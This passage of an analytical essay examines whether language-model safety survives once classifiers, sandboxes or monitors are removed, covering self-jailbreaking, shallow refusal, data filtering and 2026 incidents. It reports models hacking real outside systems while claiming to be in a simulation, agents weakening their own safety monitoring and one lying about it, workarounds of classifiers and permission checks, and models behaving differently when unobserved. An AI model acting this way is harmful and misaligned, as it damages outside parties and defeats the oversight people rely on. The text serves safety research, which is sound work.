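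Developers can also change a classifier after release. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in August 2026 Anthropic cut Fable 5's biology blocks by about 85 percent because the classifiers were stopping too many harmless requests. A safety test of the whole product can therefore go out of date even if the model stays the same.

Anthropic has also begun to use blocking classifiers during training. After several of its models broke into outside systems, it built a classifier that stops a model from probing or escaping its test environment. It then added a similar classifier to some of its reinforcement learning environments, with modifications to avoid giving the model an incentive to evade it, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

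That incentive is hard to avoid, because penalising each block also favours escape attempts that the classifier misses, while blocking without a penalty teaches the model little. Models trained this way could have learned to depend on the classifier, so testing them without it would be especially informative.

### Refusal in the first few words

Learned refusal is part of the policy, so nobody can switch it off as they would a classifier. But it may cover only a narrow range of situations. In 2024, Qi and colleagues argued in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* that the safety training of the time mainly changed the first few words of an answer. The model usually continued the way the answer began, whether with a refusal or with compliance.

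This is a coverage gap, because these models' training had rarely included examples of stopping partway through a harmful answer. Qi and colleagues made refusal more robust by training models on answers that began harmfully and then turned into refusals. These examples trained the models to recover, much as corrections in near-collision states trained the robots.

### Refusal after reasoning training

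Developers often keep training a model after it has learned to refuse, for example to improve its maths. Yong and Bach (2026), in *Self-Jailbreaking*, tested nine open models that had learned to reason step by step, mostly from maths, science or coding problems. They gave each model 313 clearly harmful requests. The original models gave harmful answers to fewer than 5 percent, while the reasoning models did so for 60 to 95 percent.

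The reasoning models still recognised harmful requests. When Yong and Bach asked three of them to classify the requests, the models were right 95 to 99 percent of the time. But their written reasoning often contained a made-up excuse for helping, such as that the user might be a security professional or writing a story. This behaviour, which Yong and Bach call self-jailbreaking, accounted for only about 20 to 60 percent of the harmful answers, so there must be other causes too.

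To test whether the excuses mattered, the researchers stopped one model at each excuse and made it rewrite the sentence until the excuse was gone. They tracked two directions in the model's internal activity, one associated with compliance and the other with seeing a request as harmful. The excuses raised activity along the compliance direction and lowered it along the harmfulness direction, while the rewritten sentences hardly changed either. Strengthening the harmfulness direction just after an excuse often made the model refuse again.

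The repair needed little data. One of the models had learned to reason from just 1,000 examples. Yong and Bach repeated its training from the original model, adding 50 examples of careful reasoning about safety. The retrained model gave harmful answers 4.9 percent of the time, compared with 80.2 percent without the added examples, and was just as good at maths and science. In about 37 percent of its safe answers, the reasoning still contained an excuse, but the model refused anyway.

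The repair worked less well on requests designed to get around safety training. The model gave harmful answers to 19.7 percent of these, down from 90.7 percent. Another model had a similar rate with the full set of about 1,000 safety examples, so more examples of the same kind may not help much.

### Why another study found little erosion

Cho, Song and colleagues, in *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff*, reached a more optimistic conclusion about reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. In this method, a program checks the model's answers to maths or coding problems and rewards correct ones. They compared it with supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates worked solutions.

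Their theory treats each answer as following one of several paths. A path has a probability $s$ of being safe and a probability $g$ of solving the task. Training also penalizes the model for moving away from its starting behaviour, and $\beta$ is the strength of that penalty. At the optimum, each path's probability changes in proportion to $w = e^{g/\beta}$, so average safety changes by

$$\Delta \bar{s} = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(s, w)}{\mathbb{E}[w]}.$$

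This has the same form as the Price equation in the previous section. If safe and unsafe paths are equally likely to solve the task, safety stays the same.

This argument's weakness is that it treats each prompt separately. Training on maths never rewards or penalizes an answer to a harmful request, but a network uses the same weights for maths problems and harmful requests. A change that helps with maths can therefore also affect refusal, and only a test can show how much.

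Cho and colleagues ran such tests on five sets of harmful prompts. On average, the share of harmful answers fell by 3.2 percentage points after training with verifiable rewards and rose by about 25 points after supervised fine-tuning. The table combines their results for all 1,418 prompts.

| Starting model | Further training | Harmful answers before | Harmful answers after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | Imitation (s1.1) | 10% | 44% |
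| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | Imitation (OpenThinker) | 10% | 25% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | Verifiable rewards, maths | 10% | 14% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Verifiable rewards, maths | 15% | 17% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Verifiable rewards, code | 15% | 15% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Verifiable rewards, maths | 26% | 29% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Verifiable rewards, maths (GRPO) | 60% | 51% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Verifiable rewards, maths (REINFORCE++) | 60% | 39% |

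The average decrease comes entirely from the last two rows. Their starting model already gave harmful answers to 60 percent of the prompts, so training had little refusal behavior to remove. In the other four comparisons, training with verifiable rewards increased the share of harmful answers by up to 4 percentage points. The increase for the 32B model is probably too large to be due to chance.

The models in the first three rows all started from the same model, and imitation damaged refusal much more than verifiable rewards did. But imitation also improved maths performance far more. On a set of competition maths problems, the starting model scored 13 percent, the model trained with verifiable rewards scored 17 percent, and the two imitation-trained models scored 53 and 60 percent. Verifiable rewards may have preserved refusal partly because they changed the model less. A fairer test would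 compare models that had gained equally in maths.

Yong and Bach's results also suggest that reinforcement learning is not always safe, because they found the problem in UniReason, a model trained from Qwen3-14B with reinforcement learning alone. Another of their models, Nemotron, is weaker evidence because its reinforcement learning followed imitation training, which may have caused the problem.

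The two studies also scored answers differently. Yong and Bach counted an answer as harmful even if it was mostly unhelpful but contained one useful detail. Cho and colleagues used a classifier that ignored vague or minimal answers, which would lead to lower rates of harmful answers. The studies agree that imitation training clearly eroded refusal in s1.1-32B, the one reasoning model that both tested.

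Ordinary later training can therefore weaken refusal even when it includes no harmful examples, much as the agent in the hill game forgot the edge once it stopped falling off. But Yong and Bach argue that forgetting alone does not explain this, because the models can still identify harmful requests.

### Knowledge left out of the training text

A model can't reveal what it doesn't know, so one safeguard is to remove dangerous text from its training data. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien and colleagues removed text that could help someone make biological weapons, then trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on the rest. The models showed no noticeable loss of unrelated abilities.

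They then tried to restore the missing knowledge by training the models further on text about biological threats. The models resisted up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens of this training, more than ten times what existing safeguards added after training could withstand. By comparison, training on 1,000 ordinary reasoning examples undid most of the refusal in one of Yong and Bach's models. Although one test measured knowledge and the other willingness, the results suggest that restoring missing knowledge is harder than removing refusal.

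Filtering dangerous material out of the training data deliberately creates a coverage gap. Such a gap is dangerous for a robot, but it makes a language model less able to help build a weapon it has never read about. The model still hasn't learned to act safely, though. O'Brien and colleagues found that their filtered models could use dangerous information when it appeared in the prompt, for example in search results. A model with internet access may therefore also need a refusal layer or a classifier.

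More capable models may also be able to work out some of what their training text left out. In one of Anthropic's June tests, models predicted how genetic changes affect the assembly of a simple virus's outer shell, which is useful in gene therapy but could also help someone design a dangerous virus. Mythos-class models did better than specialised protein models, although Anthropic had not explicitly trained them for this task. Their training text presumably included plenty of biology, so the test doesn't show whether they can work out omitted knowledge, but it is a reason not to assume that results from small models will hold for much larger ones.

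### Models that broke into real systems

In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its models had gained unauthorized access to three organisations' systems while being tested on their hacking skills. It later found a fourth incident. Each model was supposed to find a hidden piece of information in a sealed test environment. The models were told in their prompts that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. They were running without the cyber safeguards used in the public versions, as is standard in such tests.

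In a longer assessment published in September, Anthropic blamed two faults. One was biased reasoning, in which a model explained away evidence that it was on the real internet. The other was recklessness, meaning a willingness to cause harm to finish a task. In the most serious incident, Mythos 5 released malicious software to the public and got into an outside company's database, while repeatedly writing that it was in a simulation.

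Anthropic's researchers reran parts of that incident with altered evidence. When they made it clearer that the environment was real, Mythos 5 was more likely to acknowledge possible harm but usually carried on, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. Claude Opus 4.7 had recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the test allowed the attack. When they added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, Opus 4.7 went ahead much less often.

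These models were not reliably safe without the classifiers. Anthropic found that Fable 5's classifiers would have blocked the three incidents it studied in detail. But the incidents don't show that training with a filter made the models careless, because the classifiers were added after the models were trained.

The sealed environment is a more plausible source of learned dependence. Like a filter, it stops an attack from harming anyone outside. A model that practises hacking only in such environments never sees the damage an attack can do, and might learn to assume that its targets are never real, which would fit the biased reasoning. The investigators did find biased reasoning in records of reinforcement learning, but it did not become more common as training went on, and they could not identify a single root cause.

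There is better evidence that training tasks with flawed rewards can cause this kind of behaviour. Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 environments in which it could earn reward by cheating. In later simulations, the model broke out of its test environment, attacked outside systems and repeatedly tried to get around safety monitoring. Neither the same model before this training nor several public Claude models behaved as badly. The experiment does not show that rewarded cheating caused the July incidents.

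In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80 percent of runs, compared with about 30 percent for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. The newer models took such actions only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated, so the results may not predict what they would do to real systems. In a separate test, adding more safety-related environments to reinforcement learning reduced biased reasoning. This suggests training can improve how a model behaves when the classifiers are off.

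Anthropic also checked whether its monitors would have detected the incidents. One type of monitor, which reads a model's written reasoning after the fact, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because, based on that reasoning, it would have wrongly classified the environment as simulated. The model and the monitor would have made the same mistake, so multiplying their separate error rates would understate the risk that both fail.

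### Agents that weakened their own monitoring

Some agents have interfered with safeguards that were still running. In October 2026, ABC News reported OpenAI's account of two agents that took routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. One of them then falsely denied it. OpenAI had no satisfying explanation, but suggested that the agents might just have been too persistent in pursuing their tasks.

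Anthropic found rare cases during internal use in which Mythos 5.1 worked around safety classifiers or faulty permission checks, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised. In a few other cases, the model started other agents without permission checks. Together, these cases made up less than 0.01 percent of the outputs Anthropic monitored. Anthropic concluded that the model was trying to finish the user's task and had no goal of its own.

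OpenAI has also disclosed that its models escaped from a sealed test environment through a previously unknown flaw. According to ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents*, OpenAI has published an independent review of the incident by METR, which evaluates AI systems.

These cases are not evidence of filter dependence either, because the safeguards were in place when the agents worked around or weakened them. The robot experiments offer little guidance here because a drone's policy can only propose movements and cannot edit the program that checks them. An agent with access to a company's computers may be able to change its own monitor, so its developers have to protect the monitor from the agent as well as test how the agent behaves without it.

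### Which predictions carry over

The first prediction, that good performance with the filter on will not predict performance with it off, very likely holds for external classifiers too. Fable and Mythos are the same model, yet they behave very differently on cyberattack tasks. The reason differs from the one in human practice, where people learned less because they practised with guidance. The classifiers changed only what the public could get from a finished model.

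It is plausible that language models will learn least from a guard that corrects them without signaling the error, because the two-answer example gives the same result as the speed example for robots. Confidence should be moderate until someone trains a model behind such a guard and then removes it. Confidence should be even lower that removing a guard gradually works better than removing it suddenly, because none of these language-model studies compared the two. The 50 safety examples show that a little continued practice can preserve refusal, but they did not test gradual removal.

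The prediction about unpractised situations has more support. Refusal was weaker partway through an answer, and Yong and Bach's repaired model did worse on requests unlike its safety examples. Before the July incidents, Anthropic had never tested a hacking exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and could not be solved within its permitted scope. None of these cases isolates the effect of a filter, so they are better evidence that safety in general transfers poorly to new situations than that filtered training has a special weakness.

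A language model may be able to detect from its prompt or surroundings whether anyone is watching, just as participants in the guidance experiments could tell when the help was gone. In this respect, language models are more like people than like robot policies. Mythos 5 more readily acknowledged that its actions might have caused harm when researchers told it that no outside observer would see its answers. A filter-off test may therefore mislead if the model can detect that the filter is off or that it is being tested.
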